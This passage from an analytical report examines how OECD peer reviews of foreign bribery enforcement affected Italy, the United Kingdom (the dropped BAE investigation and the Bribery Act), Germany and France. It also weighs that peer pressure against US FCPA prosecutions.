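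Italy received some of its full marks for modest steps. It met three recommendations with one two-day workshop in Naples, because they asked for training on how judges should treat evidence. Another recommendation asked Italy to "consider" a policy for companies that report themselves, and Italy received full marks after deciding that the policy was unnecessary. For nine of the 18, the Working Group noted that it would check later whether the measures made a difference in practice.

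Italy openly refused some of the recommendations. Since 2009 its Supreme Court has required prosecutors to prove points of foreign law, such as whether the person bribed counted as an official in their own country. The Convention's definition of a foreign official should make this unnecessary, and the Working Group called the requirement a "clear contravention" of Article 1. The Ministry of Justice decided against legislation, though it promised to look for a solution compatible with Italian legal principles. Italy also rejected a national database of investigations, which the group had first requested in 2011, because, it said, the database would infringe the autonomy of each prosecutor's office. The group replied that many members have one without that effect.

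A company can be charged with foreign bribery in Italy for only five years, compared with 15 for an individual. Italy defended the difference by arguing that criminal investigations drain companies' resources and damage their reputations. One would expect similar reasoning from a government protecting its exporters, although a legislator could sincerely apply it to any corporate crime. Italy is also one of three countries in the group that cannot fine individuals for foreign bribery. It promised bills that would introduce fines of up to €30,000 for individuals and raise the maximum fines for companies by a quarter, to between €387,800 and €1.55 million depending on the offence. The group considered both proposals too low, and in any case it gives credit only for laws that parliament has passed.

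One of the recommendations that Italy did carry out arose from the Nigerian case. Another party to the Convention had asked Italy to drop charges against one of that party's nationals, and Italian officials passed the letter on to the prosecutors and the trial judge. The ministry now forwards such requests without the foreign government's text. The peer review had uncovered an apparent attempt by a fellow party to influence a prosecution, but the follow-up does not name the country.

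Meanwhile, enforcement declined in the two years after the report. Italy opened one new investigation and began no new proceedings, and ten of the 11 people and companies who went to trial were acquitted. Two years is a short period, and the review is very unlikely to have caused the decline, but it did not prevent it. The Working Group asked Italy for another report in October 2026 on five of the unfinished recommendations, including those on foreign law, fines and the five-year limit.

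### Measures against a country that does not comply

The Working Group can repeat a review, in what it calls a bis evaluation, if the country's performance is inadequate or if attendance at the first visit was so poor that the examiners could not judge the country. Phase 4bis follows the same procedure as Phase 4 but concentrates on the worst faults.

Paragraph 78 of the guide lists eleven further measures for continued failure. The group can demand progress reports at every meeting, appoint a few members to monitor the country, or have its chair write to the responsible minister. It can invite the country's ambassador to a meeting and ask the government for an action plan. It can send a technical mission to discuss solutions, or a high-level mission to confront ministers. The public measures are a statement of concern, an online list of high-priority recommendations, suspension of the country's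 move to the next phase, and a due diligence warning that the country's failures may justify extra checks on its companies.

The group need not take these steps in a set order, and it can devise others. However, the guide requires a confidential warning before a due diligence warning. Suspension keeps the country under review in its current phase instead of letting it move on to the next.

None of the measures is a legal penalty. The group cannot fine a government or authorise trade sanctions against it. A letter to a minister falls far short of the penalty of more than 30 needed in the invented contract. Most of the measures give officials extra work and embarrass them. The due diligence warning is different because it could make the country's companies lose business, and the group has now used it against Türkiye.

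In practice the group matches the measure to the problem. Denmark was late with the follow-up reports it owed after its 2023 review. At the March 2025 meeting its delegates apologised, and the group decided to invite the Danish ambassador to the next one, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). The group adopted Denmark's follow-up at that next meeting, in late June (OECD, 2025). Denmark had fully implemented six recommendations, partially implemented 12 and not implemented 37, according to the National Law Review, though the Working Group acknowledged some progress in enforcement. The invitation may have sped up the report, which may have been on its way already, but it could not have brought about the 37 missing reforms in three months.

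The Working Group held a technical mission and a high-level mission to Slovenia in February 2025, both partly online. It welcomed the government's political commitment to changing the law and gave Slovenia until March 2026 to report on selected recommendations and on enforcement. Such missions can help an official who already wants a reform and needs a reason to put it before the cabinet. They also let a reluctant government delay reform for another year by promising to act.

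At the same March meeting, the group dealt with letters to ministers, action plans, missions or special monitoring for seven countries besides Denmark and Slovenia: Germany, Hungary, Mexico, Norway, Peru, Poland and Spain. It judged Poland's action plan insufficient and asked for a new one. Together, the nine countries make up about a fifth of the parties. This shows that the group does pursue laggards, including rich and influential ones, but a letter from the chair probably embarrasses a government less when so many others have received one.

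### How two other reviews differ

Most of the OECD group's members also undergo reviews under the UN Convention against Corruption, and its European members belong to the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO). All three systems use questionnaires, foreign experts and a written report, but they differ in how much control the reviewed state keeps.

In the first phase of the UN reviews, the state and its reviewers had to agree on the final report, and the full text stayed confidential unless the state chose to publish it. A government could therefore bargain over criticism and then keep most of it private. GRECO is closer to the OECD model, since it adopts reports collectively and later grades the state's compliance with each recommendation. It needs the state's permission to publish, which members nearly always give, while the OECD can publish without it.

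The UN system also lets the state under review largely decide what role civil society plays, and it relies heavily on governments' self-assessments, according to *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism*, a submission by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of campaigning organisations. An OECD team can compare a prosecutor's account of a dropped case with what journalists and defence lawyers say about it.

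The largest difference between the OECD and UN reviews may be how often they check on earlier recommendations. The United Nations (2009) planned a first phase of two five-year cycles, each covering different chapters of the treaty. States were to report progress on earlier recommendations in the next phase, but U4's *How to make the UN Convention against Corruption’s Implementation Review Mechanism more effective*, a brief from a Norwegian research centre, finds that the UN still had no systematic follow-up. A government could therefore go a decade or more without any official follow-up on a recommendation. Under the OECD review, Italy had to report on each of its 48 recommendations within two years.

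In December 2025 the parties to the UN Convention against Corruption adopted Resolution 11/2 on a second phase of reviews, which includes calls for more transparency and wider participation, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Finalizing the UNCAC IRM next phase key review documents* (2026). They approved the detailed documents in Vienna on 6 November 2026, and reviews should begin in mid-2027. *Coalition Welcomes The Adoption Of Of The Documents For The Next Phase* (Huter, 2026) reports that campaigners are optimistic. But the parties adopted the documents by consensus, so governments that dislike scrutiny had a say in how much of it they will face.

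The OECD's rules may not work as well elsewhere. The Working Group consists mostly of rich democracies, while the UN treaty covers nearly the whole world. The OECD countries may have accepted strict reviews because they already trusted one another more. If so, copying the rules would not reproduce the results.

### Costs and blind spots

Reviews are fairly cheap for the OECD because governments do much of the work. The lead countries pay their own experts' travel, the reviewed country pays for answering the questionnaires and hosting the visit, and the OECD pays its own staff. Even so, Bonucci and Daniel describe tight budgets and governments tired of overlapping reviews by different organisations. The Working Group held four plenary meetings in 2024 and three in 2025, and scheduled three for 2026.

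The review cycles are slow. According to the guide, Phase 4 would take five to seven years, but it has taken about ten. Italy's full reviews came in 2001, 2004, 2011 and 2022. Given the five-year limitation period, an Italian company that paid a bribe just after the 2011 review could have been safe from prosecution for about five years by the time the examiners returned.

The reviews also depend on what governments disclose. The OECD's 2022 report says in a footnote that Italy's figures on investigations and proceedings "cannot be verified", and such figures are probably least reliable where a government is protecting its companies. The Working Group partly makes up for this by monitoring the press itself, though this finds only allegations that journalists have already reported. It knew of nine allegations involving Italy that the Italian authorities apparently did not know about. In six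 other cases, the authorities had missed the press reports and learned of the allegations elsewhere.

The meetings are closed, on the theory that officials speak more frankly in private. This is plausible, since a delegate is more likely to admit that a ministry is obstructing a case if the press will not report it. But closed meetings also prevent outsiders from knowing whether the group softened a report between the first reading and the third, or at whose request. The OECD publishes written submissions from companies and campaigners only if the reviewed country agrees.

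Published criticism also needs readers to work as public shaming. Bonucci and Daniel say that the reports reach only "a narrow specialist audience", and people at the June 2026 consultation complained that information about the reviews was hard to find. Some asked for shorter summaries and yearly enforcement figures. They were more cautious about publishing country comparisons, because readers would treat them as league tables, which governments resist and can learn to game.

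## United Kingdom: the dropped BAE investigation and the Bribery Act

The Working Group's criticism of the United Kingdom had many more readers than most of its work. In its OECD annual report for 2008, the group described that year's review of the country as its "highest-profile examination yet". British prosecutors had stopped investigating whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, had bribed Saudi officials, and journalists, campaigners and two courts were also following the affair. Parliament later replaced Britain's bribery laws, but the prosecutors never reopened the case.

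### The investigation

From the mid-1980s BAE supplied Saudi Arabia with Tornado jets and other equipment under Al Yamamah, a set of agreements between the British and Saudi governments. The agreements were worth £43 billion, according to the New Law Journal's *Doubts over UK corruption ability*. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles Britain's largest fraud and bribery cases, began investigating in late July 2004, although there had been serious allegations since at least 2001. Examiners from the Working Group had visited London shortly before, and their 2005 report criticised the years of inaction, according to the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008). The visit may have prompted the investigation, but the only evidence is the timing.

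In October 2005 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents and consultants. BAE's lawyers wrote confidentially to the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, a government minister who also oversaw the SFO. They warned that the investigation would almost certainly lose Britain its "largest export contract in the last decade", a sale of Typhoon fighters. *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), a High Court judgment, quotes much of the correspondence that followed.

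Goldsmith asked the rest of the government for its views on the public interest, and pointed to Article 5's ban on weighing economic interests or relations with other states. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, replied that such considerations might still count towards "an early view" of whether an investigation was viable, and set them out at length. Matthew Cowie, who ran the case at the SFO, objected that every major inquiry into defence contracts was likely to have economic and political consequences. Article 5 would therefore mean nothing if governments could set it aside whenever those consequences looked serious. In January 2006 Goldsmith let the investigation continue.

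By July the SFO was about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. Prince Bandar bin Sultan, a senior Saudi official, then allegedly told the Prime Minister's chief of staff to get the investigation stopped, or Saudi Arabia would abandon the Typhoon purchase and end its intelligence and diplomatic cooperation. The government never expressly admitted this, but its lawyer told the High Court to proceed on the facts as alleged. Bandar had no opportunity to give his account in those proceedings.

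Goldsmith still thought in October that it would be wrong to drop a sound case because of Saudi threats. Helen Garlick, the SFO's assistant director, wrote that the government was repeating the previous year's arguments and that the harm it had predicted then had not happened. Robert Wardle, the SFO's director, met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times. The ambassador told him that "British lives on British streets" were at risk if the Saudis stopped cooperating against terrorism. In early December Wardle was considering whether BAE might plead guilty to limited corruption charges. While he was doing so, the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, urged Goldsmith to think again about national security. Wardle ended the investigation on 14 December 2006. The SFO announced that it had given no weight to "commercial interests or to the national economic interest".

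### Security or trade?

There are good reasons to believe Wardle. He later testified that his instinct had been to stand up to the threats. Garlick, who had been sceptical in October, asked in December how the SFO could justify going on if its investigation "caused another 7/7", meaning the London bombings of July 2005. Wardle also had an easier reason to drop the case, because Goldsmith considered the evidence weak. BAE said the Saudi state had approved the payments, and under the law of the time it could argue this in its defence. Baroness Hale, one of the judges who later heard the case, said that "a lesser person" might simply have agreed with Goldsmith, according to the legal blog Head of Legal.

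Critics could point to Blair's own words. In his letter to Goldsmith, he acknowledged that Article 5 ruled out economic and diplomatic considerations, but also mentioned the "critical difficulty" that the investigation was causing for the Typhoon negotiations. In June 2007 he told reporters that continuing the investigation would have cost "thousands" of British jobs. Bandar had recently spent a week in Paris negotiating over French fighters instead. The British and Saudi governments signed the Typhoon deal in September 2007.

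The evidence on security was also thin. The SFO relied on the ambassador and never consulted the intelligence services directly. BAE had described the embassy's part in the Typhoon negotiations, so the examiners thought this reliance could raise concerns about unconscious bias. Goldsmith spoke to the head of the intelligence service on the day of the decision but, by his account, was told only that the Saudis "might" withdraw their cooperation.

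The alleged threat covered both the fighter order and intelligence cooperation, so a prosecutor who dropped the case only to save lives would also have saved the order. Wardle probably acted out of fear for lives. Ministers had reason to protect both lives and the order, and no later document can show which reason would have been enough on its own.

### What the courts said about Article 5

Two campaigning groups, The Corner House and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision. On 10 April 2008 the High Court ruled it unlawful because Wardle had not shown that he and the government had done all they reasonably could to resist the threat.

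The judges found Article 5 more difficult. They accepted that it allows prosecutors to consider national security, because it leaves each country's ordinary rules on prosecution in place and because a state has a basic right to protect its citizens' lives. But a country's security depends partly on cooperation with other states, which depends on good relations. A government could therefore present almost any fear for its relations with a powerful state as a fear for its security, and Article 5 would then prevent very little.

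The judges could see only one way to decide when a prosecutor may drop a bribery case for security reasons. International law excuses a state for breaking an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", so a prosecutor could drop a case only if nothing else would keep people safe. The judges declined to apply this test, an approach they called "cautious, perhaps pusillanimous". They thought that the Convention needed one interpretation for all its parties and that the parties had given the Working Group the authority to supply it.

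The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling on 30 July 2008. It held that Wardle had acted within his discretion when he put protecting British lives above the investigation, according to the New Law Journal's *Constitutional law* (2008). Baroness Hale agreed reluctantly and called it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should feel obliged to give way, according to The Corner House's *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008).

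The Lords held that Article 5 did not bind Wardle, because Parliament had never made it part of British law. Wardle had also testified that he would have stopped the investigation even if he had thought the Convention forbade it. Transparency International's *TI (UK) regrets the end of the judicial review* (2008) concluded that only the Working Group could now find Britain in breach.

### The Phase 2bis review

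The Working Group expressed serious concern about the dropped investigation in January 2007. In March it repeated its concerns and ordered a further examination, which would also cover the faults in Britain's bribery laws, according to the OECD (2007). That June the British government admitted that it had withheld key information from the group, according to Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007). The High Court later noticed that an official's description of what Britain had told the group that winter did not mention the explicit Saudi threat.

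Canada and France led the review, and their examiners visited London from 1 to 3 April 2008. They had sent 125 questions. British officials responded with a memorandum that did not refer to the questions and left many unanswered, including some on Al Yamamah. The examiners got much of what they needed from the campaigners' lawsuit, which had forced the government to release its internal letters. Without it, the group would have had to judge the decision largely from the government's own account.

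France was also the country whose fighter jets Bandar had been discussing in Paris. Rivalry gives exporting countries a strong reason to examine one another's excuses closely, which helps peer review work, but it also gives the government under review a reason to doubt its reviewers' motives.

The group adopted its report on 16 October 2008. The High Court had left the meaning of Article 5 to the Working Group, but the examiners thought it inappropriate to interpret the article's scope in a report on one country, so nobody has settled where relations with another state end and national security begins. The campaigners' *International Watchdog Criticises Cancellation of BAE Investigation* (The Corner House, 2008) announced that the group had found a breach. The examiners wrote only that new information had "reinforced and intensified" their serious concerns about whether the decision was consistent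 with the Convention.

The examiners proposed a test of procedure. They assumed for the sake of argument that security could be a valid reason to drop the case, and asked how hard anyone had tested that reason. They wrote that when a case also involves exports and diplomacy, prosecutors should subject the security argument to "strict scrutiny", and the government should look for alternatives to dropping the case. Britain could have protested to the Saudi government, consulted its allies, or told the UN Security Council that a member state was threatening to withhold cooperation against terrorism. The examiners found very little sign that it had considered any of these options. British officials had told the Saudis that the SFO was independent, but apparently not after the threat. The ambassador had advised that the Saudis would find it hard to believe that a prime minister could not stop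 an investigation.

Reviewers can apply this test by reading documents, without having to judge secret intelligence. But a government could pass it by keeping better records and still drop the case.

On the Saudi case, the group recommended only that Britain consider reopening it if the circumstances changed sufficiently. The group was much firmer about legislation. It asked Britain for a written progress report at every meeting and warned that failure to pass an effective law "potentially triggers the need for increased due diligence" over British companies by their business partners and development banks.

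### BAE's settlements

Garlick had said in December 2006 that the Americans might take up the case, and in 2007 the US Justice Department opened an investigation. BAE settled with the British and American authorities in February 2010. In the United States it pleaded guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the government, including about its measures against bribery, and paid $400 million. The American charges partly concerned payments and benefits connected with the Saudi fighter deals.

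In Britain BAE agreed to pay £30 million and pleaded guilty to failing to keep proper accounting records of payments to an adviser on a radar sale to Tanzania. In December a judge fined the company £500,000, and the rest of the £30 million, less costs, was to go to the people of Tanzania. The American penalty was more than eight times the £30 million at the exchange rate of the time. Neither country convicted BAE of bribery, and the British settlement did not cover the Saudi contracts.

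### What the Bribery Act changed

Parliament passed the Bribery Act on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 1 July 2011. It replaced statutes from 1889 and 1906 and an old common law offence, all of which overlapped in confusing ways.

Under the old law, prosecutors could convict a company only if they proved that someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was involved. This was harder to prove for larger companies. According to the OECD report, prosecutors had charged just one company with bribery since 1906, and it won on appeal.

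Section 7 of the Act makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery. If an employee, agent or subsidiary pays a bribe to win business for the company, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. This applies even if its directors knew nothing about the bribe, so a company can no longer protect itself by keeping them ignorant. The offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain.

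Section 6 of the Bribery Act creates a separate offence of bribing a foreign official. A company can no longer defend a payment by saying that the official's government tolerated it; written law must permit it. This removes the doubt that troubled Goldsmith in the BAE case. The Act also ended the requirement for the Attorney General, a politician, to approve bribery prosecutions, and gave the decision to the heads of the prosecuting agencies. But it did not write Article 5 into British law, so a future director of the SFO could again drop a case on Wardle's grounds.

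### What caused the Act

Reform began domestically in 1998, when the Law Commission, the official body that proposes changes to English law, called the bribery offences "uncertain and inconsistent". The government promised a new law in 2000. A parliamentary committee attacked the draft bill of 2003, ministers abandoned it in 2005, and in 2007 they sent the subject back to the Law Commission. Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) said of the government's promise to legislate, "Eight years later, it is still promising to do so 'next year'". This process would probably have produced a clearer offence eventually, even without the OECD's reviews.

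The Bribery Act might well have left out companies. The Law Commission proposed no reform of corporate liability in its November 2007 consultation because it believed that the OECD had already accepted British law on that point. In January 2008 the Working Group wrote to correct this. It pointed out that it had found New Zealand's rules inconsistent with the Convention, that those rules rested on the same British precedents, and that the United Kingdom had approved the finding. The SFO also protested, calling the omission "a missed opportunity". Business representatives preferred to postpone the question. The Law Commission's final proposals, published in November 2008, included an offence for companies that failed to prevent bribery. This offence is the clearest sign of the reviews' influence on the Act, although the SFO was pushing in the same direction.

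Mark Pieth, who still chaired the Working Group, wrote in the OECD annual report that the group's monitoring was "meaningful and effective". Britain's earlier record supports that claim less well. The group had criticised Britain's law in 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2007. Parliament responded in 2001 by extending the old offences to foreign officials, but after that ministers maintained that the law already complied and that further change was merely "desirable". The examiners concluded that Britain lacked the political will. The scandal over BAE was what had changed by 2008.

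The scandal alone might have led to a different reform. Parliament's inquiries after the BAE decision concentrated on the powers of the Attorney General, and the examiners were surprised at how little attention participants paid to Article 5. Without a Working Group demanding a bribery law at every meeting, the press and Parliament could easily have focused their anger on constitutional questions. The timing is also consistent with the group having influenced the government. In October 2008 ministers were promising only a draft bill for the coming session, while the group said it expected a bill in Parliament in 2009. The government introduced one in November 2009.

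Lady (2021), in *The United States' Global Campaign Against Foreign Bribery*, argues less generously that American pressure pushed reluctant states such as Britain into banning foreign bribery, and that the bans give way when important national interests are at stake. If so, Britain would have passed a law even without the reviews, if only to deal with its own companies before American prosecutors did. The argument fits the dropped investigation very well but is less convincing on the Act. The American investigation may have added urgency, but the bill was already before Parliament when BAE pleaded guilty, and the investigation does not explain why the Law Commission changed its mind about companies.

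Business opinion does little to explain the Act, since companies had asked for delay. They had more influence after it passed, when the government postponed the Act's start until it had published guidance on what "adequate procedures" meant.

The reviews therefore probably affected the Act's contents and timing, but only after the scandal had given ministers a reason to act on them. They did not get the Saudi investigation reopened. A new law spread its costs thinly across all exporters and applied only to future bribes, whereas reopening the investigation would have hurt one very large employer, put a newly signed contract at risk and invited the same Saudi threat again.

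### Enforcement since 2008

In June 2008, Transparency International's *Mixed messages on fighting foreign bribery, says TI report* (2008) named Britain and Japan as the two largest exporters that were lagging on enforcement. Britain won its first foreign bribery conviction that summer, against the head of a small security company who had paid two Ugandan officials £83,000 to win a £210,000 contract. He received a suspended sentence. By then the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) and the City of London Police had 24 investigations open.

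Larger cases followed after 2014, when prosecutors gained the power to make deferred prosecution agreements. In such an agreement a company pays and reforms, and prosecutors drop the charge if it keeps its promises. A judge has to approve the terms. The SFO's main results against companies for bribery abroad include these:

| Company | Year | Outcome | Amount to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bank | 2015 | Deferred prosecution | $32 million |
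| Rolls-Royce | 2017 | Deferred prosecution | £497 million |
| Airbus | 2020 | Deferred prosecution | €991 million |
| GPT | 2021 | Guilty plea | £30 million |
| Amec Foster Wheeler | 2021 | Deferred prosecution | £103 million |
| Petrofac | 2021 | Guilty plea | £77 million |
| Glencore Energy UK | 2022 | Guilty plea | £281 million |

Rolls-Royce and Airbus are the kind of large exporters that a government might want to protect. However, the Working Group's examiners were troubled by the lenient form of the Rolls-Royce settlement. The company had bribed for decades and had not reported itself; the SFO first learned of the matter from an internet post. Hatchard (2017), in *How Well Are We Doing?*, asks when the SFO would ever prosecute a company if not in a case like this.

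The SFO has had less success against individuals than against companies. It charged no individuals in the Rolls-Royce case, and in 2021 and 2022 the Court of Appeal overturned three convictions in a case about Iraqi oil contracts because the SFO had failed to disclose evidence to the defence. In 2024 it charged several former Glencore employees.

Of the later cases, GPT most resembled Al Yamamah. GPT was a British subsidiary of Airbus that supplied communications equipment to the Saudi National Guard under an agreement between the two governments. The SFO did bring this case to court, although the contracts were far smaller than BAE's. The company admitted corruption, but in 2024 a jury acquitted two men accused of arranging the payments. The defence had argued that British officials knew about the payments and approved them.

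The Working Group last reviewed Britain in full in March 2017, with examiners from Norway and South Africa. They praised the SFO's record as proof of its independence, but two of the weaknesses that Hatchard describes go back to the BAE affair. The Attorney General could still dismiss the SFO's director at any time, as the group had pointed out in 2008. British officials replied that a dismissal over a particular case was "inconceivable in practice". The SFO also had to ask the Treasury for extra money to investigate its largest cases, which in effect let ministers veto them, though inspectors had found no sign that ministers had done so. Two months after the review, Prime Minister Theresa May promised to merge the SFO into the National Crime Agency, which answers to the Home Secretary, but the merger never happened.

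Since then the SFO has joined a taskforce, formed in 2025, with French and Swiss prosecutors. In October 2026 Britain was considering new incentives for people to report bribery, according to Morrison Foerster.

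## Germany and France: peer review or American prosecutors?

American prosecutors have punished many foreign companies besides BAE. Some scholars think that this, more than criticism from the Working Group, gets governments to enforce their own laws. Germany and France offer a good test because both have been under review since around the time the Convention took effect, and the two highest American penalties for foreign bribery up to 2016 were against Siemens, a German company, and Alstom, a French one. Yet Germany had punished dozens of people when France had barely started.

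### The argument for foreign prosecution

In 2014 Brewster presented American prosecution as an alternative to pressure between governments. Governments have no clear standard for judging when another state's lax enforcement breaches the convention, while an American prosecutor only has to show that a company broke American law.

*Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) describes how such cases became common. From 1977 to 1996 American authorities brought 40 FCPA cases, and the ten largest penalties averaged less than $10 million. Brewster thinks the authorities deliberately went easy on American exporters whose rivals could still bribe. From 1997 to 2016 they brought 428 cases, and the ten largest penalties averaged $484 million. Seven of those ten fell on foreign companies. Prosecutors could now be strict without putting American exporters at a disadvantage, so businesses kept supporting the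 law.

The FCPA covers companies listed in the United States and foreign companies that take any step towards a bribe on American soil. It also requires listed companies to keep accurate accounts. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter link these accounting rules to the growth in foreign cases in the mid-2000s in *Policeman for the World*.

Penalties have to be large because prosecutors miss many bribes. In the invented example, a government gained 30 by tolerating bribery on a contract worth 100. If American prosecutors caught one bribing company in five, they would have to take more than 150, one and a half times the contract's value, from each company caught to cancel that gain. The small fines of the FCPA's first two decades could hardly have had that effect.

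### Siemens

Until 1999 German companies could legally bribe most foreign officials and deduct the cost from their taxable income. In February of that year a new law extended the ban on bribing German officials to foreign ones. German law still did not make companies criminally liable, but the authorities could impose administrative fines on them and confiscate their profits.

Siemens, one of Germany's largest employers, kept paying bribes. American regulators later counted 4,283 between 2001 and 2007, worth about $1.4 billion. German prosecutors opened the case. They searched the company's Munich offices in November 2006, and the American investigation followed. In October 2007 a Munich court ordered Siemens to pay €201 million. On 15 December 2008 the company agreed to pay another €395 million in Germany and $800 million in the United States ($450 million to the Justice Department and $350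 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission). In total, Siemens paid about $1.6 billion, roughly half to each country. Nearly all the German money was confiscated profit, because the maximum fine was then €1 million.

Siemens is therefore a weaker example of American pressure than the record penalty suggests. Germany had acted first, against a company it had strong economic reasons to protect. But American law did affect the investigation. Siemens had listed its shares in New York in 2001 and had a great deal to lose there. It hired an American law firm to run an internal investigation, offered an amnesty to employees who came forward, and shared what it learned with the prosecutors in Munich, who would probably have found much less without that help.

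The case of the German carmaker Daimler fits the American explanation better. American regulators began investigating Daimler in 2004, and Germany concluded its first foreign bribery case in 2005. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman 2011), a statistical study of American influence, uses this sequence as one of its main examples. However, the German law was six years old by then and bribery cases take years, so a first result around 2005 would not have been surprising even without the American investigation.

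### Germany after Siemens

When the Working Group reviewed Germany in March 2011, it counted 69 people and six companies punished in 20 cases. By the end of 2017 the totals had reached 328 people and 18 companies in 67 cases, according to the OECD (2018). The increase is partly due to better records, since the earlier count left out cases settled without a conviction. One case accounted for 72 of the people.

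German prosecutors often use other charges, such as commercial bribery or breach of trust. Only 83 of the 328 people received a sanction for bribing a foreign official, and 43 of those settled without a conviction. The examiners found the use of other charges pragmatic but had trouble checking the results. Germany gave them anonymised cases that often left out the size of the bribe or even of the penalty, and some of the figures came "from memory".

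The United States has prosecuted only a few German companies, so its prosecutions cannot have directly caused most of these cases. German tax auditors found some of them, and others began with requests from foreign investigators or reports by companies. Few other parties to the Convention regularly detect bribery through tax audits.

The reviews probably had some effect on penalties. The title of OECD's *Germany's strong foreign bribery enforcement should be matched with tougher sanctions* (2011) summarizes the group's verdict, and in 2013 the German parliament raised the maximum fine for companies from €1 million to €10 million. By March 2013, Germany had fully implemented 13 of the group's 25 recommendations and partially implemented another four.

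The group made less progress on holding companies liable. In 2018 it complained that prosecutors had held companies liable in only a quarter of concluded cases. The government prepared a bill that would have tied fines to a company's turnover, but it lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term in 2021. OECD's *Germany Phase 4*, a follow-up report, said the lack of enforcement against companies had shown the limits of the existing system.

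### France under criticism from two sides

France made foreign bribery a crime in 2000 and stopped companies from deducting such bribes from taxable income, according to Soulier Avocats' *Fighting foreign bribery*. It then did little to enforce the law. In its 2012 review the OECD reported five convictions in twelve years, only one of them against a company, which was appealing. By the 2014 follow-up, France had implemented four of the 33 recommendations fully, 17 partially and 12 not at all, according to Compliance Week. It had opened 24 new proceedings since the review, but no company yet had a final conviction. In October 2014 the Working Group took the unusual step of issuing a public statement on France, noting that the group had asked for "important reforms" two years earlier.

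Meanwhile, American authorities were punishing France's largest companies. Alstom, which built power stations and trains, pleaded guilty on 22 December 2014 and agreed to pay $772 million, the largest criminal fine for foreign bribery until then. It had paid more than $75 million in bribes to win about $4 billion in contracts in countries including Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Alstom was then selling most of its power business to the American company General Electric, and some French politicians suspected that the prosecution had pushed it to sell.

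| Date | Working Group | American authorities | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Phase 1 review | | Bans foreign bribery |
| 2004 | Phase 2 review | | |
| 2010 | | Technip pays $338 million and Alcatel-Lucent $137 million | |
| 2012 | Phase 3 review | | |
| 2013 | | Total pays $398 million | Creates a financial prosecutor's office and raises penalties |
| 2014 | Public statement and critical follow-up | Alstom pleads guilty | |
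| 2016 | | | Passes Sapin II |

The 2013 reforms had a domestic cause. The budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, had admitted to hiding money in a foreign bank account, and the government responded by creating a national prosecutor's office for serious financial crime. That office later brought the main foreign bribery cases.

The causes of the 2016 law, Sapin II, are harder to separate, because the group's statement and Alstom's plea came within about two months of each other. Neither kind of pressure had worked quickly. France passed the law after 16 years under review and six years after the settlements with Technip and Alcatel-Lucent.

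### What lawmakers said about Sapin II

Sapin II, a law passed in December 2016 and named after the finance minister, Michel Sapin, requires companies with at least 500 employees and more than €100 million in turnover to run anti-corruption programmes. It created the French Anti-Corruption Agency to inspect them. It also introduced a settlement procedure, the *convention judiciaire d'intérêt public* (CJIP), under which a company pays a fine of up to 30% of its average annual turnover and may have to reform under the agency's supervision. If a judge approves the settlement, the company avoids a conviction, which could bar it from public contracts.

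When the government introduced the bill in March 2016, it said it wanted to bring French law up to the best European and international standards and improve the country's image abroad. The Working Group had recently criticised the government in public, so one would expect it to give these reasons.

The Council of State, which advises on bills, objected to the settlement procedure, and the government took it out. Members of the National Assembly then put it back. Its supporters argued that French companies were paying huge fines to the American treasury because France could not settle such cases itself.

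The debate suggests that the peer reviews and the American cases affected different parts of the law. The reviews plausibly prompted the general aim of meeting international standards, but the American cases explain much better why deputies insisted on settlements. The debate is imperfect evidence, because politicians do not always give their real reasons, and appealing to national sovereignty was an easy way to win support for a procedure that looked lenient.

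### Airbus and the latest French review

French prosecutors soon began to share cases with the Americans. In 2018 the bank Société Générale paid France and the United States about €250 million each over bribes in Libya. In January 2020 Airbus, in which the French, German and Spanish governments hold shares, agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle with France, Britain and the United States. France received about €2.1 billion of this, and the United States received much less. American prosecutors accepted that France and Britain had stronger claims to the case.

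Brewster and Dryden predicted this kind of bargain in *Building Multilateral Anticorruption Enforcement* (2018). They compare it with trade policy, where other governments accepted binding dispute settlement partly to restrain unilateral American action. For bribery, they expected an informal version, in which American prosecutors would leave more cases to countries that enforced their own laws. A government that expects the United States to fine one of its companies can keep much of the money at home by bringing its own case.

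The Working Group's next verdict, OECD's *France's major achievements in fight against foreign bribery need to be preserved* (2021), reflected the change. By March 2024 France had punished 31 companies and 26 people in 25 cases, according to OECD's *Phase 4 Evaluation of France* (2024). Germany had punished more than twelve times as many people by the end of 2017, but fewer companies. France's settlement procedure probably explains much of the difference, since only companies can use it. Eight companies had settled there since the 2021 review, with fines totalling almost €264 million.

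The same report gives the best French evidence that peer review alone can have an effect. A 2021 law had limited preliminary investigations to two or three years, which is very short for a case that depends on foreign bank records. The Working Group objected, and in November 2023 France allowed much longer investigations. There is no sign that American prosecutors were involved. But French prosecutors and judges also wanted more time, so the reviewers may have strengthened a domestic campaign instead of starting one.

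French enforcement has continued. In July 2026 the Anti-Corruption Agency imposed its first fines, €350,000 on an unnamed company and €60,000 on its legal representative, according to *Is the French Anti-Corruption Agency Stepping up its Enforcement Role?* (Schleifer, 2026). *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports another joint settlement by France and the United States, with a medical device company. The company was evidently Balt, a French firm. *U.S. Justice Department Reaches Resolution on Corruption Case with French Company* (Zagaris, 2026) describes the case, in which Balt was accused of bribing a senior doctor at a state hospital in France. For the Americans this was foreign bribery, though the payer and the official were both in France.

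### Twenty times more likely?

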